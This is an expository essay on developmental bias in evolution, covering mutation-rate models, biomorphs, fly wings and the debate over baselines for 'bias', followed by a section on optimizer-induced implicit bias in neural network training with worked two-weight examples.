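Lev Yampolsky and Arlin Stoltzfus published such an explanation in 2001. In *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause* (2018), Stoltzfus thinks Maynard Smith and his coauthors would surely have used it in their 1985 paper if they had understood it.

He compares evolution to a blind robot climbing a mountain. The robot reaches out and touches a hold, then may or may not move onto it. Reaching represents the arrival of a variant, and moving represents its spread through the population. If the robot is more likely to move onto higher holds, it climbs. If it also reaches to the left more often, it climbs up and to the left, and on rough ground it tends to end up on a peak to the left of where it started.

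Suppose two variants, A and B, would both be improvements, and neither exists yet. The population has *N* individuals, each with one copy of the relevant gene. If A arises at a rate of *u*(A) per birth, about *N* × *u*(A) new copies appear in each generation. Most disappear by luck within a few generations, because their few carriers happen to leave no offspring. When the advantage *s*(A) is small, each new copy has a chance of about 2*s*(A) of escaping this early loss and becoming established. A therefore becomes established at a rate of about 2*N* × *u*(A) × *s*(A) per generation, and the same formula applies to B. Dividing one rate by the other cancels 2*N*, which gives the odds that A is established before B:

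odds of A before B ≈ [*u*(A) / *u*(B)] × [*s*(A) / *s*(B)]

Doubling how often a variant arises therefore has the same effect on these odds as doubling its advantage.

In a population of 10,000, suppose A arises in one birth out of 100,000 and has an advantage of 0.01, meaning that its carriers leave 1 per cent more offspring than the usual form. B arises in one birth out of 10 million and has an advantage of 0.05. A new copy of A appears about once in 10 generations and has a 2 per cent chance of becoming established, so A becomes established about once in 500 generations. A new copy of B appears about once in 1,000 generations and has a 10 per cent chance, so B becomes established about once in 10,000 generations. A arises 100 times as often as B and each copy is 0.2 times as likely to become established, so the odds are 100 × 0.2, or 20 to 1, in favour of A, although B's advantage is five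 times as large.

Once A is established, it needs roughly 500 generations to reach half the population, and a copy of B that arises in the meantime can overtake it. Allowing for this lowers A's odds of taking over to about 10 to 1.

Stoltzfus reports simulations of populations ranging from 100 to a million. One variant had a fitness advantage of 0.02 and the other 0.01, but the less fit variant arose up to 1,000 times as often. In populations of 100 and 1,000, the results were close to the formula. Larger populations departed from it, but the bias still influenced which variant won. In populations of 1,000, he also varied the strength of selection 200-fold and found that the effect of the bias did not change. If bias and selection were forces pushing against each other, stronger selection should have reduced the effect.

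Fisher and Haldane's argument against biased variation does not apply here, because selection favours both variants. The bias only affects which one arises in time, and selection then spreads it.

### When the bias stops mattering

The result depends on the population waiting for new variants. Stoltzfus explains this with two kinds of restaurant. At a buffet with five apple pies and one cherry pie, a customer who prefers cherry will take cherry. At a sushi conveyor with five salmon dishes for every tuna dish, a customer who prefers tuna may still eat more salmon, because the dishes arrive one at a time. When Stoltzfus started his simulated populations of 1,000 with both variants already present, each at a frequency of only 0.5 per cent, the difference in how often they arose had essentially no effect on the outcome.

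He attributes the buffet view to the architects of the Modern Synthesis, who thought that populations stored enough variation to meet any challenge. This helps explain why they gave so little weight to bias. If populations did store that much variation, the architects were largely right that selection would choose the fittest variant no matter how often development produced it.

A very large population behaves like the buffet even if it starts with neither variant. In a population of a billion, about 10,000 new copies of A and 100 of B arise in every generation. A is more common at first, but B's carriers multiply faster. At these rates, B becomes more common than A after about 150 generations, when each is still only about a third of 1 per cent of the population. B then takes over.

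Now add a variant C, which would have an enormous advantage but which development cannot produce.

| Variant | Rate per birth | Advantage | New copies per generation among 10,000 | New copies per generation among a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| B | 1 in 10 million | 0.05 | 0.001 | 100 |
| C | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

A larger population makes up for B's low rate, which is a bias, but no population is large enough to produce C, which an absolute limit rules out. In Stoltzfus's buffet analogy, only an absolute limit matters, because a customer who prefers cherry pie will settle for apple only if there is no cherry pie.

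An absolute limit holds in populations of every size, but it changes what evolves only if the form it rules out would have been favoured by selection or could have spread by drift. A bias matters most when new variants are rare and more than one of them would be an improvement. Its effect may be temporary. If B can arise from A as easily as from the original form, then in a population of 10,000 where A has become fixed, B will replace it after about another 12,500 generations on average. The effect lasts longer if B arises less easily from A than from the original form.

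In practice, a variant that arises very rarely can look like one that cannot arise. A variant that arises in one birth out of 10¹⁸ would appear in a population of 10,000 about once in 100 trillion generations. Comparing related species with very different population sizes could help distinguish a bias from an absolute limit. If there is only a bias against a fitter variant, it should appear more often in large populations, but if there is an absolute limit, it should appear in none. However, species with different population sizes usually differ in other ways, including what selection favours. *From genotypes to organisms* (2020) points out that biologists typically see only the final outcomes of evolution, which makes it hard to tell what part the arrival of variation played.

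### Where unequal rates come from

Variants can arise at different rates even if every mutation is equally likely. The DNA triplet ATG, for example, codes for the amino acid methionine. One single-letter change turns it into a triplet for valine, two give leucine and three give isoleucine. If all these changes are equally common, isoleucine arises three times as often as valine. This bias comes from the genotype–phenotype map. Stoltzfus argues that a bias from development may affect evolution in the same way as a bias in mutation.

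*Synthetic circuits reveal how mechanisms of gene regulatory networks constrain evolution* reports an experimental example in which researchers put two artificial gene circuits into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Both circuits produced a stripe of gene activity, a pattern important in embryos, but by different mechanisms. Mutations led to different new patterns in the two circuits. So the variants available to a lineage can depend on how it builds a feature, even when the feature is the same. The experiment doesn't show which of the new patterns would spread under selection.

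### Biomorphs

Martin and colleagues studied both arrival and spread in Dawkins's biomorphs. Nine genes, each a whole number, determine a biomorph's shape. Eight set the directions and lengths of its lines, and the ninth sets the number of rounds of branching. The team allowed seven values for each of the first eight genes and eight for the ninth, which gives 46,118,408 genotypes. They drew every figure on a grid of 30 by 30 squares and counted figures that filled the same squares as one phenotype.

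There were about 9.8 million phenotypes. Some came from about 100,000 genotypes each, but roughly 9 million came from only two each. One reason is that a biomorph with few rounds of branching never uses some of its lines, so changing the genes for those lines has no effect and many genotypes produce the same simple figure. Some bias towards simple figures remained even when the team fixed the number of rounds.

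The team also simulated a population without selection, much as Alberch had imagined, by making all figures equally fit. In the simulation, 2,000 individuals reproduced and mutated for 100,000 generations. The team followed three figures. The most common appeared in about seven individuals per generation, and the next appeared about once in 28 generations. The rarest appeared only twice in the entire run, so someone who examined a few generations would probably have thought that the population could not produce it.

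Another simulation tested whether such a bias matters when selection is also acting. Only the original figure and two improved ones could survive. Mutations of the original produced one improvement about 50 times as often as the other, but the rarer one was fitter. Each population had 500 individuals and a mutation rate of one in 10,000 per gene, and the team ran the simulation 1,000 times for each combination of fitness advantages. They counted an improvement as having taken over when more than 70 per cent of the population carried it.

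For every combination they tried, the rarer improvement was unlikely to have appeared by the time one of the two had taken over. It did best when its advantage was much larger than the common improvement's, though a larger advantage could not make it appear any sooner. It was slightly more likely to appear when the common improvement had only a small advantage, because the common one then took longer to spread.

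The simulation is good evidence that a bias of this size can outweigh a difference in fitness. It does not show how often this happens in nature, because the set-up favoured the effect. The population was small, with only about one mutation every two generations, and no single mutation could turn the common improvement into the rare one. Martin and colleagues also estimate that most of the biomorphs Dawkins illustrated are complex figures that few genotypes produce. If each has about two genotypes, there is no bias among them.

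Dawkins had used biomorphs to show that selection can reach very rare forms, and the new study doesn't contradict him. The team found a path of 13 mutations from a dot to a beetle-like figure. If a lineage took one of the 18 possible mutations at random at each step, its chance of following that exact path would be about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Selection can make reaching the figure far more likely if each step is an improvement. A bias in which forms arise has the most influence when there is no such series of improvements.

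The study also shows why a claim about an absolute limit needs to specify a starting point. Even from one phenotype that could change in more ways than most, a single mutation could produce only 261 others, so more than 99.99 per cent of all biomorphs had a rate of zero. Those biomorphs all exist somewhere on the map, though, and a form that one mutation can't produce may be reachable in two. For instance, to turn a line from pointing up to pointing down, the relevant gene has to change from 1 to 0 and then to −1.

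### Faster in some directions, slower in others

In 2018 Uller, Moczek and colleagues argued in *Developmental bias and evolution* that treating developmental bias and natural selection as alternative explanations is a false dichotomy. The two act together, and bias can speed up or slow down adaptation, depending on whether selection favours the variants that development readily produces.

The breeder's equation, extended to more than one trait, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the length and depth of a bird's beak each have a heritable variance of 5. If they vary independently, selection of a given strength changes the beak by 5 units per generation, whichever direction it favours. Now suppose development links them, so that long beaks are usually deep. The total variance is still 10, but 9 of it lies along the line from small beaks to large ones, and 1 along the line from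 short, deep beaks to long, thin ones. The same strength of selection now changes the beak by 9 units per generation if it favours large beaks, but by only 1 if it favours long, thin ones.

This effect does not depend on new variants arising, so it qualifies Stoltzfus's point about the buffet. When a trait varies continuously, a bias can change how fast a population evolves even if the population has plenty of variation. A population under steady selection for long, thin beaks should still evolve them eventually, unless the variance in that direction is zero. But if several beak shapes work well, the bias may affect which one the population reaches first.

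The Extended Evolutionary Synthesis research project's summary of the paper, also titled *Developmental bias and evolution*, suggests that bias may help explain why some groups produce so many species. Its example is cichlids, a family of fish in which distantly related species have evolved strikingly similar features. A shared way of developing could make the same features likely to arise repeatedly. But similar environments could also have favoured them, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence of bias.

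### Selection as the source of the bias

Uller and colleagues also argue that selection can change the bias itself. A match between common variants and evolved forms is therefore not enough to show that development directed evolution. Selection may have favoured certain forms for so long that it altered development to produce them more readily. The bias would then match the course of evolution even if it had done little to cause it.

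Rohner and Berger (2025) examined this possibility in *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings*. A fly's left and right wings share the same genes and nearly the same environment, so differences between them mostly reflect chance events in development. The researchers used these differences in the fly *Sepsis punctum* to measure which aspects of wing shape vary most easily. They also used earlier measurements of how mutations alter the wings of *Drosophila melanogaster*. They compared both sets of measurements with the wings of more than 900 species from 43 families, whose lineages had been diverging for up to 185 million years.

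Across ten dimensions of wing shape, the amount of evolutionary change correlated closely with the variation caused by mutation (0.89) and with the differences between left and right wings (0.87). These correlations seem to strongly support Alberch's view that development guides evolution. A shortage of variants still cannot explain why fly wings have changed so little, because mutation supplies far more variation than such slow evolution required. Drift alone should have made the families differ about 10,000 times as much as they do.

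Most of those mutations might be unusable because they do harm elsewhere in the body, as Galis and colleagues argued about extra fingers. Rohner and Berger looked for such harm in 71 genetic lines of *Sepsis punctum*. They found no relationship between wing shape and survival, lifespan, speed of development, body size or early reproduction, although they acknowledged the experiment could have missed subtle effects. They also found little evidence that the most variable aspects of wing shape had evolved fastest.

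They suggest instead that selection on combinations of wing traits, related to how wing shape changes with body size, influenced both how wings develop and how they evolved. Other biologists doubt on theoretical grounds that selection can shape the effects of mutations in this way, so the explanation remains uncertain. But the study does show that a bias can predict evolution well for reasons other than a shortage of other variants.

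The objection is weaker against the bias in RNA shapes, since selection did not shape the physics of folding. It also does not affect the Yampolsky–Stoltzfus model, which starts from the rates at which variants arise now, whatever produced them. If selection in the distant past made A arise often and B rarely, A is still more likely to arise first today. The origin of the bias matters more when biologists explain a long history, because development and selection may each have altered the other many times.

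An experimenter can avoid this uncertainty by imposing a bias from outside. Stoltzfus describes a 1997 experiment in which Cunningham and colleagues let the virus T7 adapt in the presence of a chemical that causes some mutations more often than others. Mutations that cut a protein short evolved 11 times, and all 11 were of the type the chemical causes more often. The virus's past could not have produced this bias, so the result is good evidence that a bias in mutation can affect adaptation. It is less direct evidence about bodies, where the bias comes from development. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025) still describes the influence of such biases on evolution as an active research question. A comparable experiment on animals would have to change which variants their embryos tend to produce without changing which variants are useful, and follow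 the population as it adapted.

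## The dispute over what counts as unbiased variation

Statisticians call an estimate biased when it departs systematically from the true value. By the same standard, anyone who claims that development biases the production of variants should be able to describe an unbiased supply, but the 1985 definition does not include such a description.

### Relative to a theory or to a process

Salazar-Ciudad (2021), in *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?*, quotes Stephen Jay Gould's answer, which defines constraints as sources of change, or restrictions on it, outside the "stated causes within a favored theory". The theory he had in mind was the Modern Synthesis, whose main stated cause is natural selection. Development counts as a constraint because it affects the course of evolution but is not selection. The definition covers causes that promote change as well as those that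 prevent it, so it allows for Gould's positive sense of the word.

Under this definition, however, something can stop being a constraint without any change in the embryo. A biologist whose theory of evolution included development would have no reason to call development a constraint, and might call selection one instead. Schwenk and Wagner later argued, much as Amundson had, that constraints are always relative to a stated process. For example, stabilising selection on a lizard's tongue is a constraint relative to genetic drift, but not relative to selection itself. Defining constraints this way seems an improvement, because people who favour different theories can still agree on which process they are discussing.

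A process can serve as a baseline only if researchers can work out what it would do unhindered. Biologists can do this for drift, as Rohner and Berger did for fly wings. It is harder for selection, because they can predict its path only after assuming which variants are available.

### The isotropic expectation

Salazar-Ciudad calls the assumption that variants are equally likely in every direction the isotropic expectation, and says that biologists rarely state it.

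Alberch and the 1985 paper had already denied that variation is even. Salazar-Ciudad goes further and argues that there was never any reason to expect even variation, so it makes no sense to describe development as causing a departure from it. An animal's form exists only because cells divide, contract, stick together and signal to one another. Without these activities there would be no limbs at all, so development can't be what stops limbs from varying in every direction.

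His example is a simulated sheet of cells. Cells along the front edge release a signal that weakens with distance, and the other cells contract on one side in proportion to the signal they receive, so the sheet bends most sharply near the edge. Mutations that change the strength of these interactions can alter how much the sheet bends overall, or how quickly the bending fades with distance from the edge, but they can't make the bending increase again further back. That would take a very different network of genes and signals. Producing it would require many mutations that change which parts interact, and he expects such mutations to be fairly rare. The simulation covers only one simple mechanism, but his general point doesn't depend on its details, because any direction of variation needs some mechanism that can produce it.

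Cao and colleagues raise the same problem about limbs. They do not see what evidence could show how a limb would develop if the mechanisms that build limbs did not constrain it. They also reject the idea that genes define a wide range of forms which development then narrows. Genes make no foot at all without development, so they object to calling a lizard's foot with 13 toes genetically possible but developmentally impossible.

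These critics are right that no experiment can remove development and observe what remains. But Alberch's breeding experiment could still test one of his two hypotheses, which predicted even variation, because an experiment can refute an implausible prediction. Salazar-Ciudad himself suggests that Alberch framed the issue this way to persuade people who expected isotropic variation. If hardly anyone expects it now, refuting it again would teach biologists little.

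Another weakness of the isotropic expectation is that "equally likely in every direction" has no fixed meaning until someone chooses the scales of the axes. Suppose a species of bird has beaks that average 40 millimetres long and 10 millimetres deep, and both measurements typically vary by 1 millimetre. The variation is even in millimetres. On a percentage scale, which is also valid, length varies by 2.5 per cent of its average and depth by 10 per cent, so the same beaks vary mostly in depth.

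### Eyespots and expected forms

Salazar-Ciudad thinks the choice of baseline affects how biologists interpret their results. In 2002 Beldade, Koops and Brakefield reported an experiment on the two eyespots of a butterfly's forewing. They bred some butterflies for a larger front eyespot and a smaller rear one, and others for the reverse. The eyespots clearly responded to this selection, and the researchers concluded that developmental constraints were absent. Salazar-Ciudad replies that development is still part of the explanation, because the new eyespots arose through changes in development.

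He is right, but the same would have been true if the eyespots had not responded. The experiment's specific finding is that development does not tie the sizes of the two eyespots firmly together. That finding does not require assuming that variation is normally equal in all directions.

Salazar-Ciudad would replace both "constraint" and "bias" with "variational properties". A developmental mechanism's variational properties are the forms it produces when mutations change the strength of its interactions or when the environment changes. He prefers this term to "evolvability" because its definition doesn't refer to usefulness. Evolvability is often understood as the capacity to produce adaptive variation, and that capacity depends on the environment as well as on development.

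A biologist who knew a population's variational properties could work out which forms to expect and compare them with the forms present. If only a few of the expected forms were present, either selection had been strict or drift had been important. Salazar-Ciudad admits that biologists do not yet understand development well enough to do this properly.

### Mechanistic and variational constraint

Cao and colleagues separate two meanings of "developmental constraint". A variational constraint is a limit that development places on the production of variation in a population, as in the 1985 definition. A mechanistic constraint is a structure or process that restricts another process in the same organism, typically one on a smaller scale. For example, when researchers confine stem cells to a flat patch of a particular shape, the patch can guide where the cells switch on the gene *Brachyury*.

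The baseline problem largely doesn't apply to mechanistic constraints, because an experimenter can remove the restriction and compare real cells with and without it. This comparison can also show that a restriction makes new structures possible. For example, gastruloids, a kind of stem-cell-based embryo model, formed somites and a neural tube together when researchers added Matrigel at the right time. Matrigel is a gel that stands in for some of the material that surrounds cells in the body.

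The two kinds of constraint are connected, since changing a mechanistic constraint can change which variants arise. But evidence for one is not always evidence for the other. For example, a membrane might restrict how cells move in every embryo of a species without affecting the range of adult forms.

### Uniform mutation as a baseline

*Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* replies to Salazar-Ciudad. It grants that he has a valid point, especially about development, but defends a narrower sense of the word "bias". If random mutations are uniform and the resulting forms are not, the forms show a measurable bias.

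An invented example shows the difference this makes. An organism has three genes, each with versions 0 and 1, so there are eight genotypes. A biologist can imagine four embryo shapes. After many generations of heavy mutation have made the original genotype irrelevant, the biologist examines 1,000 embryos.

| Form | Genotypes that produce it | Expected if all forms are equally common | Expected if all genotypes are equally common | Observed |
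|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round | 000, 001, 010, 011, 100 | 250 | 625 | 500 |
| Oval | 101, 110 | 250 | 250 | 400 |
| Star-shaped | 111 | 250 | 125 | 100 |
| Branched | None | 250 | 0 | 0 |

Round embryos are twice as common as expected if the baseline is uniform over forms, but 20 per cent rarer than expected if it is uniform over genotypes. The same 500 embryos are therefore evidence of a bias towards round forms or against them, depending on the baseline. The absence of branched embryos departs only from the baseline that is uniform over forms.

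Using both baselines separates the effect of development from that of mutation. Five of the eight genotypes develop into round embryos, which alone would produce 2.5 times as many round embryos as an equal share. The observed number is 2 times an equal share, or 0.8 times what development alone would produce. If no embryos died unnoticed, this remaining difference arose because mutation produced some genotypes more often than others.

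The genotype baseline is also less arbitrary, because it does not depend on how the biologist divides up the forms. If she counts slightly flattened round embryos as a fifth form, each form's equal share falls from 250 to 200, but the expected number of oval embryos on the genotype baseline is still 250.

But the 2025 reply still relies on equality among forms. Uniform mutation predicts 625, 250, 125 and 0 embryos, which are "non-uniform" only in comparison with equal numbers. The reply uses equality as a baseline for measuring how uneven the output is, and does not claim that anyone should have expected equal numbers. An economist can likewise measure inequality by comparing incomes with equal shares, without expecting everyone to earn the same. Salazar-Ciudad's objection has little force against this use.

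### Simple teeth and complex teeth

The 2025 team also defends the word "bias" because the unevenness has a predictable direction. They use conditional complexity, the amount of extra information needed to describe a form *y* when one already has a description of form *x*. If *x* is the pattern abb, then abbabbabb has low conditional complexity, because it only repeats *x* three times. For the probability that a mutation turns *x* into *y*, they propose an upper limit:

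log₂ *P*(*x* → *y*) ≤ −*a* × *K*(*y*|*x*) − *b*

Here *K*(*y*|*x*) is the estimated conditional complexity in bits, and *a* and *b* are constants. With *a* at its default value of 1, each extra bit halves the maximum probability of *y*. So mutation should mostly produce forms that are simple or similar to the existing one.

The team tested this in computer models of daily rhythms, gene networks, teeth, self-assembling tiles and proteins. In most of them, a form's probability tended to fall as its conditional complexity rose, although the team could seldom predict how steeply. The evidence from the protein model was weak. The limit is only an upper bound, and many simple forms were much rarer than it allowed.

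Salazar-Ciudad himself built the tooth model with Jukka Jernvall to reproduce the teeth of ringed seals. The team changed one randomly chosen parameter at a time and examined 19,000 mutants of each starting tooth. They also sampled the parameters more widely and found that teeth with few cusps, or points, were more common than teeth with many.

Even here, the meaning of "uniform" depended on the choice of range and scale. The team limited each continuous parameter to a range that gave realistic teeth. Sampling evenly on a logarithmic scale would have produced more small values and might have changed how common each kind of tooth was. Real DNA mutations may not change the parameters evenly either. The team accepts that uniform mutation is a simplification, but doubts that known mutation biases would greatly alter the overall pattern.

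How biased the map from sequence to shape looks also depends on whether the baseline is uniform over all sequences or over one shape's possible mutations. In the protein model, some shapes were 10 to 100 times as common as others among randomly chosen sequences, but the differences reached about a thousandfold among the mutants of a single shape.

Despite these choices, the baseline can be informative. Experiments on real developing teeth also produce simpler teeth more often than more complex ones, yet in most groups of mammals teeth seem to have become more complex during evolution. If simple and complex teeth had been equally likely to arise, fairly weak selection might explain this trend. Because mutation tends to simplify teeth, selection probably had to be stronger, perhaps because of the animals' diets. Salazar-Ciudad recommends this kind of comparison, in which researchers work out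 from development which forms to expect and then see which ones evolved. His disagreement with the 2025 team is therefore mostly about whether to call the expected pattern a bias.

### A concept that sets questions

Brigandt instead asks what biologists use the concept for. He argues that a scientific concept can be valuable because it sets a research agenda, even if it explains little by itself. In the 1980s, "developmental constraint" gave palaeontologists, morphologists and evolutionary biologists interested in embryos shared problems to work on before they had a discipline of their own. Three of the discussion groups at the 1981 Dahlem conference dealt directly with how cells, development and anatomy restrict evolution.

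In 2020 he extended this view to developmental bias. He thought there might be no single principled definition of bias, and that biologists needed a concept that brought different fields together more than they needed such a definition. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether uneven toe loss in frogs and uneven wing variation in flies are "bias" in exactly the same sense. In both cases biologists can ask how development produces the unevenness, and the answer may draw on several fields.

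This helps explain why the term has been useful for so long even though researchers don't agree on its definition. Each study still needs a baseline, however. For example, a claim that a fly's wings are biased towards one shape can't be tested until someone specifies what the wings are being compared with.

### What survives of the 1985 definition

The dispute least affects the half of the definition about limitation. To claim that a lineage cannot produce a branched embryo, a biologist has to specify the form, the lineage and the mutations allowed, but not how often the form ought to appear. Salazar-Ciudad objects that infinitely many forms have never been observed, so biologists should ask only about those they have some reason to expect. This objection limits which claims are interesting, but it doesn't make any of them false or meaningless.

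Claims of bias hold up in this dispute when they compare things that exist, because these comparisons do not require an imaginary supply of variants that development has not influenced. The Yampolsky–Stoltzfus model depends only on the ratio between the rates at which two variants arise, so its predictions are the same whatever variation is considered unbiased. Similarly, Alberch and Gale compared which toes frogs and salamanders lost under the same treatment.

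The definition also says that the developmental system causes the bias. This now has to mean that a different way of developing would have produced different variants, or the same ones in different proportions, not that variation would be evenly distributed if development did not interfere. The lack of secondary thickening in palms is still a good example of a constraint in this sense, because biologists can compare palms with oaks. No such comparison supports the broader claim that development as a whole biases variation.

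## Optimizer bias and loss preference in neural network training

Researchers can make a comparison like the one biologists make between palms and oaks by training a neural network twice from the same starting weights, changing only the optimizer, and checking whether the two results compute different functions. They call this subject implicit bias. *Control Allocation in Neural Network Optimization* (2026) describes the theory as the study of which solution an optimization procedure selects when the training objective alone does not identify a unique one.

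### A line of equally good solutions

A very small network is enough to show the problem. It has two inputs and two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. The only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and a desired output of 5, so the loss is

*L* = (*w*₁ + 2*w*₂ − 5)²

Every pair of weights with *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5 has zero loss. On a graph of *w*₁ against *w*₂, these pairs form a straight line.

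Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how strongly the loss responds to it, in the direction that lowers the loss. Here the loss responds twice as strongly to *w*₂, so gradient descent always moves *w*₂ twice as far as *w*₁. Sign descent ignores the strength of the response and moves both weights by the same amount. Greedy coordinate descent moves only the weight with the strongest response. With small steps, they end at these points:

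| Optimizer | Start | End | Output for new inputs 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 4 |
| Gradient descent | (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 7.6 |
| Sign descent | (0, 0) | (5/3, 5/3) | 5 |
| Greedy coordinate descent | (0, 0) | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 |

All four networks fit the training example perfectly, but they give different outputs for the new one. The loss can't explain why training ended at one network and not another, because it is zero for all of them. Optimizer bias is the cause when training ends at one of several solutions with equal loss because of how the optimizer moves through the weights. The first two rows show that this bias also depends on where training starts.

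If an engineer adds a penalty of 0.1 × (*w*₁² + *w*₂²) to the loss, the points on the line no longer have equal loss. The loss is 0.50 at (1, 2), 0.56 at (5/3, 5/3), 0.63 at (0, 2.5) and 1.22 at (3.4, 0.8). The lowest loss anywhere is 0.49, at about (0.98, 1.96), just off the line. All three optimizers reach this point from any start, as long as their steps shrink as they approach it. The cause is now loss preference, because this point has a lower loss than the alternatives.

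An engineer could find out why a network's weights ended close to (1, 2) by training it again from (3, 0) or with sign descent. If the weights return to the same point, the loss probably favours it. If they end somewhere else on the line, the starting point or the optimizer determined the result.

### The parameter–function map

The network's architecture, the way it combines its inputs and weights, can also change the result. It determines the parameter–function map, which is the function the network computes for each setting of its weights.

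Suppose the network stores two numbers, *u*₁ and *u*₂, and multiplies its inputs by *u*₁|*u*₁| and *u*₂|*u*₂| instead of by *w*₁ and *w*₂. Each possible value of *w* corresponds to exactly one value of *u*, so the network can still compute the same functions, with the same losses. But gradient descent now adjusts *u*. If both multipliers start at 0.01, they end near (0.16, 2.42), whereas in the original network they would end close to (1, 2). A multiplier near zero barely responds to a change in *u*, and it responds more as it grows. The second multiplier grows faster from the beginning, so its response to changes in *u* also increases faster, which widens its lead.

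Engineers use this change of variables, called Power-propagation, to obtain networks in which most weights are near zero and can be deleted. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that it would be more natural to change the optimizer. An engineer could keep the original weights and scale each weight's step by a power of its current size. In the two-weight example, multiplying each step by |*w*| gives the same path to (0.16, 2.42) if the steps are very small. Since either the map or the optimizer can produce this result, attributing it to one makes sense only if the other stays fixed.

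The effect of the map also depends on the optimizer. If sign descent adjusts *u*₁ and *u*₂ from equal starting values, the multipliers end at (5/3, 5/3), as they did without the change of variables. Pascanu and colleagues report a similar problem with Power-propagation, which in practice works much less well with Adam, a widely used optimizer that rescales each weight's step separately.

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) discuss a larger case in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*. An engineer can turn a one-layer linear network into a two-layer one by replacing its matrix of weights with the product of two matrices. If the two matrices are large enough, the same functions have the lowest loss in both networks. Yet gradient descent on the two matrices, unlike gradient descent on the single matrix, often ends at a product with a low nuclear norm, which usually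 means that a few simple patterns can account for most of the product.

The map may also favour a function because more settings of the weights produce it, which researchers can study by sampling weights at random.

### The theory up to 2020

For squared-error losses like the one above, Gunasekar and colleagues explain that gradient descent on a linear model ends at the zero-loss point nearest to where it started. Each step is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights can move only in those directions and can reach only one zero-loss point. The result is the same if each step uses a random subset of the examples. In the table, (1, 2) is the point on the line nearest to (0, 0), and (3.4, 0.8) is the nearest to (3, 0).

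The other two optimizers also end at the nearest point if distance is measured differently. For sign descent, the distance is the largest change in any one weight, and for greedy coordinate descent it is the sum of the changes. Gunasekar and colleagues showed that an optimizer does not always end at the nearest solution by its own measure of distance. In their counterexample, with three weights and two training examples, the optimizer missed that solution even when its steps were infinitely small. The optimizers in the table reach the nearest point because they train on a single example, so the direction of their steps never changes.

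Networks that sort inputs into classes behave differently. Suppose the small network only has to give a positive output for inputs 1 and 2, and the loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + *e*^−(*w*₁ + 2*w*₂)). This loss keeps falling as the output grows but never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing without limit. Only their ratio affects how the network classifies new inputs. Gradient descent still adds twice as much to *w*₂ as to *w*₁, so the ratio of *w*₁ to *w*₂ approaches 1 to 2 whatever the starting weights.

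Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved a general version of this in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017). If a linear model can classify all its training examples correctly, gradient descent with a small enough step size leads towards the maximum-margin solution, which is the boundary between the classes that lies farthest from the nearest examples. Gunasekar and colleagues extended the result to a family of optimizers, each of which maximises the margin according to its own measure of length. In the example, sign descent leads towards equal weights and greedy coordinate descent towards *w*₂ alone.

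Changing the start therefore isn't a reliable test for optimizer bias in classification. Gradient descent approaches the same ratio from (0, 0) and from (3, 0), which looks like loss preference, but switching to sign descent changes the ratio. However, Gunasekar and colleagues showed that the final direction can depend on the start and the step size with AdaGrad, an optimizer that shrinks each weight's steps according to its past gradients.

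In practice, gradient descent may not run long enough for the effect of its starting point to disappear. Soudry and colleagues found that the direction usually improves only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If the small network starts from (3, 0), *w*₂ is only 0.84 times *w*₁ when the loss has fallen to one in a million. When the loss is one in a trillion, *w*₂ is 1.24 times *w*₁, still far from twice. Since the loss falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of steps, reaching that loss takes about a trillion steps.

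The logistic loss also makes the two causes harder to separate, because no two directions have exactly equal losses during training. The ratio 1 to 2 gives the lowest loss among weights with the same ordinary length, but equal weights give the lowest loss among weights whose larger member has the same size. The direction the loss favours therefore depends on how length is measured, and each optimizer in effect has its own measure. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) compares the path of gradient descent with the lowest-loss solutions under a gradually relaxed limit on length. It proves that if either settles on a direction, the other settles on the same one.

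### Adam, Muon and equal losses

Most engineers who train large networks use more complicated optimizers than gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's step by an estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients, so its steps resemble those of sign descent. Muon, introduced in 2024, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. A matrix can be broken down into separate patterns, each with its own strength, and Muon adjusts each update so that all the patterns in it have roughly equal strength.

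Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the margin results to these optimizers and to some networks with several layers. They found that Adam tends towards a large margin relative to the largest single weight, and Muon towards a large margin relative to the spectral norm, the most that any layer's matrix can stretch an input. The proofs assume that the weights settle on a direction and that the step size shrinks over time. They guarantee only that this direction satisfies the basic mathematical conditions for a maximum, so another direction might have a larger margin.

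Their experiment fits the definition of optimizer bias well because it compares networks at equal loss. They trained small networks to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 2,048 images and ten random seeds, and stopped each run when the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Each optimizer family achieved the largest margin under the measure that the theory predicted for it. The direction of the weights changed very little during the second half of training, which supports the assumption that it settles.

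Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, showed that a small constant in Muon's calculation can change its bias. Before Muon equalises the patterns in an update, it divides the gradient by the gradient's size plus this constant, usually 10⁻⁷, which prevents division by zero. It then equalises the patterns only approximately, usually in five rounds of calculation. While the gradient is much larger than the constant, its size hardly affects the result. Once the gradient is much smaller than the constant, the divisor barely changes, so Muon's steps become nearly proportional to the gradient, like those of gradient descent. Wu and colleagues proved that in linear classification Muon then ends up with the same direction as gradient descent.

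The two-weight example shows when this happens. If the weights are the diagonal entries of a matrix, an ideal version of Muon leads towards equal weights, while gradient descent leads towards a ratio of 1 to 2. The gradient shrinks to 10⁻⁷ only when the loss is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁸. A network that stops training at a much higher loss would probably show something closer to Muon's ideal bias, even though the theorem is correct about the eventual outcome. Gronich and Vardi leave out the similar constant in Adam because it is typically negligible throughout real training. Removing Muon's constant is not enough to restore the ideal bias in the long run, because with a fixed number of rounds Muon can settle on a direction that neither theory predicts.

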